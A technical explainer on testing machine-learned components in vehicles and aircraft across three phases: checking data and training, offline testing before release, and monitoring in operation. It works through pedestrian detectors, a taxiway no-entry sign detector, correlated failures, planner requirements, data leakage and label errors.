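# Testing machine-learned components in three phases: during training, before deployment and in operation

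## The three phases and what each one tests

A machine-learned component is a part of a machine whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Cars use these components to find pedestrians in camera images, robots use them to pick a path across a room, and aviation engineers are developing ones that read no-entry signs beside a runway. People who have to show that the components are safe gather evidence in three phases. They check the data and the training run during development, test the finished model before release, and monitor it in service. They split the work this way because of how learned software is made and how it fails.

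### Data in place of a specification

In ordinary software, a person turns requirements into code. A reviewer can trace a line such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance" back to a requirement and check it. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the decision logic from a data set, and people find the result hard to interpret, according to *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023). A neural network, for example, is a long list of numbers with no line that corresponds to "pedestrian".

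Testing a learned component is difficult even before training, because its intended behaviour is hard to specify. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour fully and verify each refinement against the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that a learned component violates this assumption, using pedestrian recognition as an example. Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" leaves out wheelchair users and children in pushchairs, and does not establish whether a pair of legs visible under a van door counts. People recognise all of these without being able to write down the rule, which is why developers turn to machine learning. They collect images, mark the pedestrians by hand, and use the marked images in place of a written rule. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated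 vehicles* (2021) calls training data an "implicit specification" and adds that it is unclear how to make it mathematically precise.

Engineers can still write the top-level requirement (identify the pedestrians whom the car must not harm), trace it to a hazard, and write careful requirements for the data. But they cannot specify the step from pixels to "pedestrian", which the model learns from labelled examples. A mistake in the labels therefore has the same effect as a mistake in the requirements. If the labellers never marked wheelchair users, a model that ignores wheelchair users has fitted its training data correctly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of civil aviation authorities that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. The evidence therefore has to begin with the data, because inspecting the finished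 model alone is not enough.

### Wrong in the same way every time

Once training ends and the developers freeze the model, it is a fixed function. As *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains, identical inputs then always produce identical outputs, so if the model gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time. Safety engineers call such failures systematic. Unlike a relay's random failure after years of wear, a systematic failure has a definite cause, and under ISO 26262 only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove it.

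A function that never varies can still have a failure probability, because the inputs vary. Pai defines it as

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the frequency with which x occurs in operation, and w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian who carries an open umbrella at night and detects everyone else, and each encounter with a pedestrian counts as one input. In a dry city where these pedestrians make up 1 encounter in 10,000, the failure probability is 0.0001. In a wet city where they make up 1 in 500, the same model has a failure probability of 0.002, twenty times higher. A failure rate therefore holds only for the operating conditions it was calculated for. Running the same test images ten times also gives no more information than running them once.

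A frozen model normally gives the same answer each time it runs on the same input, but training twice can produce two different models. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) locates the randomness in training, where shuffling the order of the examples can yield a model that behaves differently even if the data and the algorithm stay the same. This distinction resolves most of the apparent conflict with Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who write that machine-learning systems can give different outcomes for the same inputs over multiple runs, and with *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which treats all such modelling as stochastic and so subject to random errors. Some models do draw random numbers as they run, and parallel processors can round their sums differently from one run to the next, so a tester should confirm repeatability on the actual hardware. Even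 a perfectly repeatable detector can flicker on the road as if at random, because two camera frames of the same person are never identical.

The remaining objection, from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), is that measuring software as if its failures were random does not help to uncover the design flaws behind them. That seems right as far as it goes. A failure rate of 0.002 does not show whether the failures involve umbrellas, so testers need to look for patterns in the failures as well as measure their rate.

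### What is under test, and where it has to work

The component includes the trained model, the hardware and software that run it, and the processing before and after it. In Pai's example, an aircraft braking system, the network examines twelve images in a row, and a later step confirms a no-entry sign only if the network detected one in enough of those images. The component can therefore still raise the alert when the network misses the sign in one image.

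A perception component turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions of pedestrians. A planner chooses the system's next movements, either from such a description or directly from sensor data. An end-to-end model does the whole job in one step, for example by turning camera images into a steering angle. It doesn't produce a list of pedestrians that a tester could compare with labelled images, so the tester must judge the driving itself.

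Perception is also easier to test on recorded data than planning is, because a planner's decision to swerve, unlike a detector's output, changes what the sensors pick up next. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) holds that engineers can validate sensing efficiently offline, using large sets of labelled data, while planning poses its own validation problems.

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as place, weather, speed and traffic, for which engineers design the system. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA says the domain should give a range for each condition, the distribution of values within that range, and any dependence between conditions, such as a top speed that drops in fog. The distribution matters because it supplies the P(x) in Pai's formula.

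Verification checks whether something meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether the requirements, or the data that stand in for them, fit the real need. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use the terms this way in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, where they validate requirements and data but verify models. Machine-learning practitioners, however, use "validation data" to mean the data with which they tune the training algorithm's settings, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) note in their survey of the field, *Machine Learning Testing*. A supplier who reports excellent validation results may therefore have passed no independent check. Hawkins and colleagues avoid the confusion by using three separate data sets: development data for training and tuning, internal test data for the developers' own assessment, and verification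 data, on which the model is tested only after the developers consider it fit for release.

### The phases side by side

| Phase | Object under test | Data used | Question answered | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time testing | Data sets, labels, the training run, candidate models | Development data and internal test data | Do the data cover the stated conditions, and has training produced a model that works on data like these? | Does the model work on data that its developers could not tune it to? |
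| Offline testing | The finished, frozen model, alone and as part of a simulated vehicle | Verification data, recorded drives, simulated scenes | How often, and in which conditions, does this exact model fail? | Do real conditions match the tested ones, and what did nobody think to test? |
| Online validation | The component at work in real vehicles, singly and across the fleet | Live sensor data, mostly without labels, and logged events | Do the assumptions behind the earlier tests hold here and now? | Which failures leave no trace that a monitor can pick up, and which have yet to happen? |

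In operation, the last row, nobody has marked where the pedestrians are, as someone did for the data used before release. A runtime monitor, a mechanism that assesses during operation whether to trust the component, must therefore rely on indirect signs. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) sorts the methods by whether they examine the input, the activity inside the network, or the output. Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) contrasts a missed pedestrian, which can be catastrophic, with a tree labelled as a street lamp, which may not change the vehicle's behaviour. A monitor can therefore catch many errors of the second kind without improving safety.

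### One pedestrian detector from data to road

Suppose a team is building a detector that must find people on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away, a requirement that Hawkins and colleagues use as an illustration. The team gathers images at all times of day, in sunlight and cloud, under street lamps and in headlights. It leaves heavy snow out of the training data because such snow is outside the operational design domain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) does the same for its pedestrian braking system. The labellers agree that when a person is half hidden behind a car, they will mark the part of the body nearest the roadway. The team counts the images by condition, finds very few from rainy nights and collects more. It then trains several candidate models, picks one using the internal test data and freezes it.

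For the second phase, a different group has been collecting images to make the detector fail in realistic ways. Its images combine difficulties that rarely occur together, such as fog, full-beam headlights and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. These tests reveal the trouble with umbrellas. The group doesn't share its images with the developers because, as Hawkins and colleagues warn, developers who know the failing image can produce a model that passes on that image but still fails on others of its kind. The developers return to the data and train a new model, which the group tests. The group then connects the detector to a simulated car to show the effect of delays that look harmless in a table of image scores. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay.

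One evening after release, heavy snow begins. EASA calls this input an outlier because it falls outside the stated range of at least one condition. A runtime monitor detects it, and the car switches to its fallback, the behaviour planned for when the component can no longer be trusted. The car slows down and hands over to the driver.

A harder case comes months later, when a town repaints its crossings with bold patterns and the detector starts to miss people standing on them. Light, weather and speed are all within range, so a range check cannot catch the problem, though comparing reports of late braking from many cars might. EASA calls this a novelty, meaning an input that lies inside the domain as written but would lie outside it if the engineers had listed the missing condition. The developers add road markings to the domain description, collect new images and retrain the detector. *Towards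 Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats a change to any safety-relevant component as creating a new unit that needs a fresh assessment, so the developers cannot simply reuse the old detector's results for the retrained one.

### Three meanings of "online"

Zhang and colleagues' survey uses "online testing" for testing after deployment, including runtime monitoring and A/B tests, in which a company splits its customers between an old and a new version and compares their responses. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues reproduce that survey's workflow diagram in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), but they mostly use "online testing" to mean closed-loop testing, in which the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes the model's later inputs. They ran their online tests in a simulator, as most researchers do, because such tests on real roads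 are expensive, slow and often dangerous. Their offline testing is open-loop, with fixed inputs that the model's output cannot affect. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021) falls between these two usages, since its online tests take place in a "real or virtual" environment.

The remaining meaning concerns learning. In online learning, a model keeps updating its parameters from data it receives in operation, whereas in offline learning the parameters stay fixed after training. A model that learned offline can still undergo online validation.

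From here on, "online" refers to real operation, and closed-loop simulation counts as offline testing because it takes place before release. Ul Haq and colleagues use the terms differently: their online testing ran in a simulator, where it exposed many safety violations that offline testing had missed. A reader who takes their "online" to mean the road would wrongly conclude that only road trials could have found those violations.

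The models are normally frozen at release. EASA's 2024 paper covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval. When EASA (2026) put a proposed new issue out for comment in June, its announcement listed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI among the additions, but not online learning. The caution is understandable, because a detector that kept learning on the road would no longer be the model that was tested. The rest of the car still changes after release, though, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* names wear, calibration drift and firmware changes among the things that can invalidate earlier evidence.

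### Where the division comes from

The oldest source of the three phases is the usual machine-learning workflow, in which developers train a model on one part of the data, tune it on another, test it on a third and then deploy it. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 144 papers, arranged testing around this workflow, with offline tests before deployment and online tests after it. They consider online tests essential because test data usually fail to represent future data fully, and offline tests cannot reproduce problems such as lost data or delayed calls. They also mention that offline testing gives no access to click-through rates, which suggests that much of the workflow developed around web services. A company can show half its customers a worse web page for a week, but testing a pedestrian detector that way would be dangerous, so the workflow had to become stricter before it could be used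 for cars and aircraft.

Lifecycle methods from safety engineering call for evidence at every stage of a product's development and use. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) treats verification as a separate stage, with some data chosen specifically to probe the model, and includes integration, monitoring and updating in deployment. Hawkins and colleagues use a similar sequence of stages to build a safety argument, which is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

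Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide testing into three different stages: the component on its own, integration and deployment, and the time after deployment. Their first stage includes both the developers' checks and the tests of the finished model. Here, those are separate phases, and integration tests before release belong to the second. The separation is worth keeping because developers may tune the model to the results of the first phase but not to those of the second.

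## Turning a safety target into a testable requirement

Testers in all three phases need to know beforehand what counts as a pass. Whether finding 95% of pedestrians is enough, for example, depends on which pedestrians the detector misses, how long it misses them for and what the car does in the meantime. Safety engineers therefore start by identifying a hazard, rating how bad its consequences could be, and setting a limit on how often the system may cause it. They then decide how much of that limit to allow the learned component, and convert that share into something a tester can measure on images or driving scenes.

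### Where the target comes from

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on how often failures may occur, with stricter limits for worse outcomes. Large passenger aircraft should have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes. For "minor" failures, which slightly reduce safety margins or slightly add to the crew's work, Pai uses a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, taken from US guidance for smaller aircraft.

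Car makers usually start from a rating instead of a frequency. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, analysed a depot where delivery vans drive themselves between washing, charging and loading. They found eight hazardous events and rated each under ISO 26262, from "quality management", for which the standard requires no special safety measures, to level C, the second highest of its four integrity levels. They wrote six safety goals and divided them between the vans and the depot's own sensors and computers. The level C rating applied to uncontrolled driving at high speed, while at controlled low speed most of the goals dropped to quality management.

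Such a rating sets how rigorous development must be, but not how many pedestrians a detector may miss. A detector with a low rating can still cause harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that teams often exempt components rated "quality management" from safety analysis, although a slightly wrong prediction from a perception model can cause an accident even when nothing has broken.

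A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. They require driving that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A report of the forum's March session on the website GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer still has to turn "a competent driver" into a numerical requirement for the camera software.

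### A No Entry sign beside the taxiway

Pai's aircraft braking aid illustrates the whole process. It detects the No Entry signs around restricted parts of an airport and warns the crew when the aircraft gets close to one. It can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots should be looking for the signs anyway, so the alert is a backup for when they are distracted, and a missing alert counts as a minor failure. The limit for the alerting function is therefore 10⁻³ per flight hour. If the aircraft relied on the detector alone, a missed sign would probably fall into a more serious class with a far stricter limit.

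The next step is to divide the limit using a fault tree, which traces an unwanted event back to the faults that can cause it. The alert can go wrong because the cockpit warning system malfunctions, hardware breaks, or the learned component fails to confirm a sign that is there. Pai adapted the tree from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) and corrected it. The original tree treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, but an alert can also fail to appear while all the equipment is working, which is the ordinary way for a learned component to fail.

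The original analysis allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. It then halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and encounters two No Entry signs. Pai gives the unit of the result as "per flight (taxi operation)", but dividing by two signs should give a figure per sign, and the next calculation concerns a single sign. The result is therefore easiest to read as the chance of missing one sign, or 1 in 5,000.

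The component has 12 images in which to find the sign. Pai doesn't repeat the derivation of that number but lists its inputs: a top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, three seconds for the pilot to react, braking at 6 m/s², and a first detection no more than 85 metres away. In a rough reconstruction, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the detector. At an assumed rate of ten images a second, the network would process 12 images in that time.

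The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. Let p be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image. If every image is an independent trial, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 7 to m = 12

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to pick m images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai treats 0.124 as the ceiling and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, which leaves a margin: at 0.1 the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. So a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten is good enough, on paper, for a component that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

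The confirmation threshold matters as much as the network. Dmitriev and colleagues used a different formula, the Poisson distribution, and chose a threshold of 5 detections out of 12 with a per-image miss rate of up to 19%. Under the formula above, that combination misses about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the limit. A lower threshold would miss fewer signs but make it easier to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai's derivation covers only missed signs, and Pai concedes that the requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false alarms.

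Another of Pai's requirements caps the share of missed images per window at 0.187, which is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. Applying this cap to every window would reject about 1 window in 9 from a network that exactly met the 0.1 requirement, even though nearly all of those windows would still lead to a confirmed sign.

### When the images fail together

This result is reassuring almost entirely because it assumes independence. In the illustrative table below, the middle column uses the formula above, and the last column assumes the opposite extreme, in which the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none.

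| Chance of missing the sign in one image | Chance of missing the sign altogether, if images fail independently | Chance of missing the sign altogether, if all 12 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| 2% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 |
| 0.02% | about 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the images fail together, the per-image miss rate must itself be 2 × 10⁻⁴, about 600 times stricter than 12.4%. The third row shows how misleading it can be to assume independence. Under that assumption, a network that misses one image in fifty would miss fewer than one sign in a billion, which is not credible.

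Real images lie somewhere between the two columns. All 12 show the same sign in the same light, through the same dirty lens. By the rough reconstruction above, the aircraft moves from 85 to 66 metres away during the window, so the sign grows by less than a third in the picture. If the network misses a faded sign in low sun in the first image, it will probably miss it in the second. But the viewing angle shifts between images, the camera shakes, and a few extra pixels may make the sign large enough to recognise. Misses therefore tend to come in runs, some short and some as long as the window.

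Pai accepts that the images are correlated and that the independence condition fails, but responds that the formula only sets the requirements and testers must then verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences. Pai also argues that random failure lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so any real network that meets the requirements will also meet the safety target.

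That argument works only if the testers check the right requirement. Suppose two networks each miss 10% of images. The first network's misses are independent and evenly spread, so the component misses 1 sign in 20,000. The second misses every image of 1 sign in 100, the faded ones facing the sun, and about 9% of all other images. The component then misses 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. Both networks pass the per-image requirement. The second fails only the requirement at the top of Pai's list, which limits how often the whole component misses a sign. Testers therefore have to run complete approaches and count missed signs. They should treat the per-image rate as a design aim, because a supplier can reach 90% detection per image without meeting the component's target.

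The same problem affects trackers, the programs that follow objects from one frame to the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a real recording in which a laser-based detector lost a dark, distant car for three frames and then found it again. If a tracker starts with a 99.9% probability that the car exists and treats misses as independent events with a 5% chance each, the three misses reduce that probability to 11%. If it instead models misses as likely to persist, the probability is still 87.5%. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore cause a system to start dropping a car that is still in front of it.

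### Which misses lead to a crash

A safety target for cars can be broken down in the same way. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) complain that published safety arguments have a claim about crashes at the top and a claim about detection rates at the bottom, with nothing in between. They connect the two by working out which sequences of errors end in a collision.

In the paper's example, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. A laser-based detector looks for vehicles ten times a second, and a tracker drops a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. Physics calculations and simulation show that the shortest dangerous lapse is 0.48 seconds, or five frames, in which the car accelerates instead of braking, starting 19.65 metres from the stopped car. A crash therefore occurs only if the detector misses the stopped car at least 14 times during an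 approach of up to 55 frames, with nine misses causing the tracker to drop it and five more causing the crash.

They then found that the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11%. Using the same kind of formula as Pai's, they calculated a chance of at most about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Crowded scenes account for nearly nine tenths of that. The detector did slightly better in those scenes, but with only 67 frames the team had to assume it might be much worse.

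The final bound, after allowing for how often the car meets a stopped vehicle, is a 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ chance of a crash in any given tenth of a second. The unit matters because an hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so even this small probability permits a crash roughly every 125 hours of driving. That figure isn't a forecast, since some of the assumptions behind the bound are pessimistic (for instance, that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash).

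Salay and colleagues make the optimistic assumption that misses are independent. They concede that this is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses one once will probably keep missing it. Which formula applies depends on whether the cause of the error affects each frame differently, as rain does, or stays the same throughout the approach, as a car's reflective paint does.

The benefit of this work is a metric that counts only dangerous errors. A general accuracy score penalises a missed van in a side street as heavily as a missed car straight ahead, whereas Salay and colleagues' metric excludes the van. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses their example and likewise counts a missed car as hazardous only if the car is inside a defined region of interest.

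The timing of missed detections matters too. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) ran simulations with Apollo, an open-source driving system, and replaced its perception with a program that received every object's true position but left some objects out. When the car followed another vehicle towards a red light, collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates made no further difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate as long as each gap was short.

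A pedestrian crossing the road reversed the pattern. The program reported the pedestrian in every frame but often lost the track, so Apollo repeatedly treated the same person as a new object. It couldn't estimate how fast the pedestrian was walking, failed to predict that their paths would cross, and didn't brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this with a fatal crash of an experimental self-driving car in March 2018. A team that chose "longest gap" as its metric because of the first scenario would have missed the danger in the second, so each hazard needs its own analysis. Some detection researchers now report the longest run of misses for each object, as *Following the Flow* (2026) does for small objects. For hazards like the stopped car, this is more useful than a more precise figure for average accuracy.

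### From "identify pedestrians" to a box on an image

Signs are easy to count because each is either confirmed or not. Other requirements must first be put in measurable terms. Hawkins and colleagues start from the crossing example, in which the component must identify people on or near the crossing in their correct position. The network outputs bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the people it has found. The requirement therefore becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Their other examples require the network to place the specified feature within 5 pixels of its true position and to identify the presence of any person with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in all the expected lighting and whatever the person's pose.

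A tester can check every one of these requirements, but they leave out much of the safety target. The size limit applies only to boxes that the network draws, so a network that draws none would satisfy it. The accuracy requirement may not rule out such a network either, because if only 5% of the test images contain a person, a network that always answers "nobody" is 95% accurate.

The size limit also sets a maximum size for the box but no minimum. Suppose the car judges distance from the height of the box. If the box is 10% too tall, a pedestrian at 50 metres seems to be at about 45 metres, and the car brakes early. If the box is 10% too short, the same pedestrian seems to be at about 56 metres, and the car brakes late. Late braking is the dangerous error, and the limit allows it. The 5-pixel rule might catch the error for a nearby pedestrian, but at 50 metres, 10% of a pedestrian's height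 in the image may be less than 5 pixels.

Turning the target into rules also loses information about how long failures last and whom they affect. Each rule applies to one image, so none limits how long the network may miss a person. An accuracy of 0.93 could mean scattered mistakes or failure on nearly everyone in a wheelchair. Hawkins and colleagues call this kind of loss a "semantic gap" and warn against relying on any single measure.

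A harder problem is justifying the 10% and the 0.93. Pai's 0.1 is derived from a limit on a hazard, using a formula that anyone can check, whereas these figures are examples with no such calculation behind them. Salay and colleagues discuss the pedestrian study that Hawkins and colleagues drew on. They find it compelling as an illustration but see no general method in it for deriving the component's requirements from the system's.

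Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking the translation through expert review and by simulating a system that meets the written requirements. The most revealing simulation would give the planner boxes that are wrong by the full amount allowed, including boxes that are too short, to test whether the car still stops in time. Such errors may matter less than expected. Piazzoni and colleagues added random errors of up to 12% to the distance of a simulated pedestrian and found no major change in how much room the car left. In one scenario, Apollo failed even when given the exact position. Tightening the box limit there would have been wasted effort, because the fault was in the planner.

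### Requirements for planners

Testers can compare a detector's boxes with labels because the pedestrian was in a definite place. A planner outputs a movement, and in most situations several different movements would be fine. In the stopped-car example, Salay and colleagues assume a policy of braking comfortably, at about 2 m/s², and stopping 4 metres short. Under that policy, a planner travelling at 40 km/h should start to brake about 35 metres away. But the car can brake at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency, so a collision remains avoidable until it is about 22 metres away. Starting to brake anywhere between those distances prevents the crash, though braking later is less comfortable for the passengers.

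Developers therefore specify the limits a planner must respect instead of the right answer. Some are traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light. Others set minimum distances, cap the risk of collision, or restrict harsh braking and swerving for comfort. Developers also need a requirement for progress, because a car that never moves satisfies all the others. *NoRD* (2026), which presents a driving model, describes NAVSIM, a benchmark of this type. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, a simulator carries it out, and the score combines safety, progress and comfort.

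A distance rule depends on accurate perception. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that an error in another vehicle's perceived speed leads to a wrong assumption about the safe distance to it. A planner's requirement should therefore state how much perception error the planner has to tolerate. Piazzoni and colleagues go further and argue that perception and planning can be called adequate or inadequate only in combination.

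Scoring a planner by how far its path departs from a human driver's recorded path can favour an unsafe path over a safe one. Suppose the human passed 2 metres to the left of a fallen ladder in the middle of a wide road. A planner that passes 2 metres to the right is just as safe but ends up 4 metres from the recorded path. A planner that drives straight over the ladder is only 2 metres from that path, so it scores better.

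In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a data set at the self-driving company Waymo partly to get around this. It contains 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. For a chosen moment in a recording, expert raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10, and at least one of the three must score above 6. The planner scores well if it stays close to a path the raters liked, whether or not the human driver took it.

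Rating paths allows for more than one right answer, but a rating is still a preference and can't be converted into a probability of collision. A team with a target like Pai's 2 × 10⁻⁴ therefore can't tell what average rating would meet it. The average can also be good even when one path is disastrous. Ratings are better suited to comparing planners than to showing that one is safe enough.

Xu and colleagues also show why the limits need an order of priority. Staying on the road and braking gently are usually sensible requirements, but when a scooter falls in front of the car, the safest plan may be to brake hard or put two wheels off the road. A metric that penalises both will give a worse plan a better score. If a developer adds up points for safety, progress and comfort, a smooth ride can offset a near miss. It is safer to set the collision limit first and use comfort only to choose between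 plans that stay within it.

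## Checking the data and the training run

Once a team knows what its detector must achieve, it can work out which examples a model needs to learn from. It writes requirements for the data, collects and labels the examples, splits them into separate sets, trains several candidate models, compares them and freezes the best one. A mistake at any step can affect the finished model without lowering its scores, so the team has to check each step as it goes.

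### From operating conditions to data requirements

Hawkins and colleagues sort data requirements into four kinds. Relevant data match the real setting, so images for a car's detector should come from a camera mounted about where the car's camera will be. Complete data cover the conditions in the operational design domain. Accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data include enough examples of each kind of object and condition.

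In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through all four for a detector of British road signs. They describe the operating conditions with six features. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it have three. One requirement is to have images of every viable combination. The full grid has 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, so at ten images each, the stop sign alone would need 17,280 images. Paterson and colleagues accept that most teams can't fill such a grid, but expect developers to identify the gaps and explain why they don't matter.

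In the worked example, the images came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that don't appear on British roads. Too few images showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. The balance requirement, an equal number of images of every sign, was harder to meet. Images of signs warning about particular animals were scarce, so the team merged those signs into one class. That is probably harmless, since a car should respond to a deer and a badger in much the same way, but merging two speed limits to even out the numbers would be dangerous.

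Balancing the data set also distorts the error rate, because it changes how often each kind of input appears. Pai's formula for the failure probability weights each input by how often it occurs on the road, so the team has to reweight its results or keep some test data in their natural proportions.

### Keeping the data sets apart

Hawkins and colleagues require three data sets and limit developers' use of two of them. Developers may use the development data freely. They may run a finished candidate model on the internal test data but must not use those data to create it. The people who hold the verification data hide them from the developers and log how they did so. The more critical the model, the greater the separation between development and verification should be, up to having a different organisation do the verification.

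The second set becomes less independent over time. If a candidate does badly on internal test images with bright sun, the developers collect more sunny images and train again. This is good practice, but after several rounds the internal score overstates the model's performance, which is one reason for having a third set.

Separate sets are also of little use if they contain near-copies of the same picture. Machine-learning engineers call it leakage when test information reaches the model during development. Driving data are especially prone to leakage because they come from video. Suppose a team takes a 20-second clip with ten frames per second and assigns each frame at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. The chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. At 36 km/h, the car moves one metre between neighbouring frames, so a model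 can do well on the test by memorising the particular pedestrians in the training frames.

Researchers in other fields have measured how much the choice of split matters. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, defines the leakage rate as the share of test images that have a near-duplicate in the training set. A random split gives a rate of 75%, and keeping near-duplicates in the same set gives zero. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measures the effect on the scores of a network that separates the colour of surfaces from the light falling on them. The network scored 17.65 decibels (higher is better) when frames were split at random, 17.28 when it trained on the earlier part of each scene and was tested on the later part, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Splitting by time within a scene removed only a quarter of the inflation because the same characters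 and materials appeared in both parts.

For driving data, the team should assign each group of frames to a single set. How the frames are grouped determines what can still leak between sets.

| Group kept together | What the split prevents | What can still be in both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Neighbouring frames of one scene | The same street, parked cars and signs on another day |
| Place | The same buildings, crossings and road markings | The same weather, season or camera fault |
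| Date | The conditions of one day or season | The same streets |

The right choice depends on what the team wants to claim. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a standard archive of time-series data, found that 41 of the archive's 128 test sets were not independent of the training data. The paper distinguishes recognising a kind of thing, which requires test subjects absent from training, from recognising a known individual, which requires only new recordings. By the same logic, a team can test a shuttle that always drives one route on new days along that route, but a car for sale across a whole country needs testing in towns that are not in the training data.

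Edited copies of an image, such as a darkened or mirrored version, belong in the same set as the original. To find near-duplicates, *E-Waste-Bench* gives each image a 64-bit fingerprint and groups images whose fingerprints differ in at most six bits. This catches copies but may fail to match two images of the same junction taken from different lanes, so the team also needs records of where and when the camera took each image.

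Components that examine several frames at once need extra care because their input windows can overlap. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the overlap between consecutive windows as (L − s)/L, where L is the window's length and s is the step to the next one. Pai's sign detector uses 12 images, so two windows that start one image apart overlap by 92%.

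When a team splits the data by group, a test set of 20,000 frames may come from only ten drives, and the score can change noticeably if the team picks a different ten.

### Errors in the labels

Labels largely specify what a component should learn, and they contain many mistakes. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four well-known data sets, with at least 11 people judging what each object was. Experts then checked a sample of images. The original labels had missed an estimated 11% of visible objects in Cityscapes and 42% in KITTI, two collections of street scenes. The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the original labellers had deliberately marked "don't care". Among clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels tall, the missing labels amounted to only 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

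The small objects still matter for safety. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) had earlier examined KITTI's pedestrians alone and found that labels were missing or badly placed for between 18% and 49% of them, depending on which pedestrians were counted. The 18% figure covers only clearly recognisable people at least 25 pixels tall, outside the "don't care" regions. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so an adult 50 metres away is about 25 pixels tall. A team that has to detect people at a crossing from 50 metres therefore can't ignore objects of this size.

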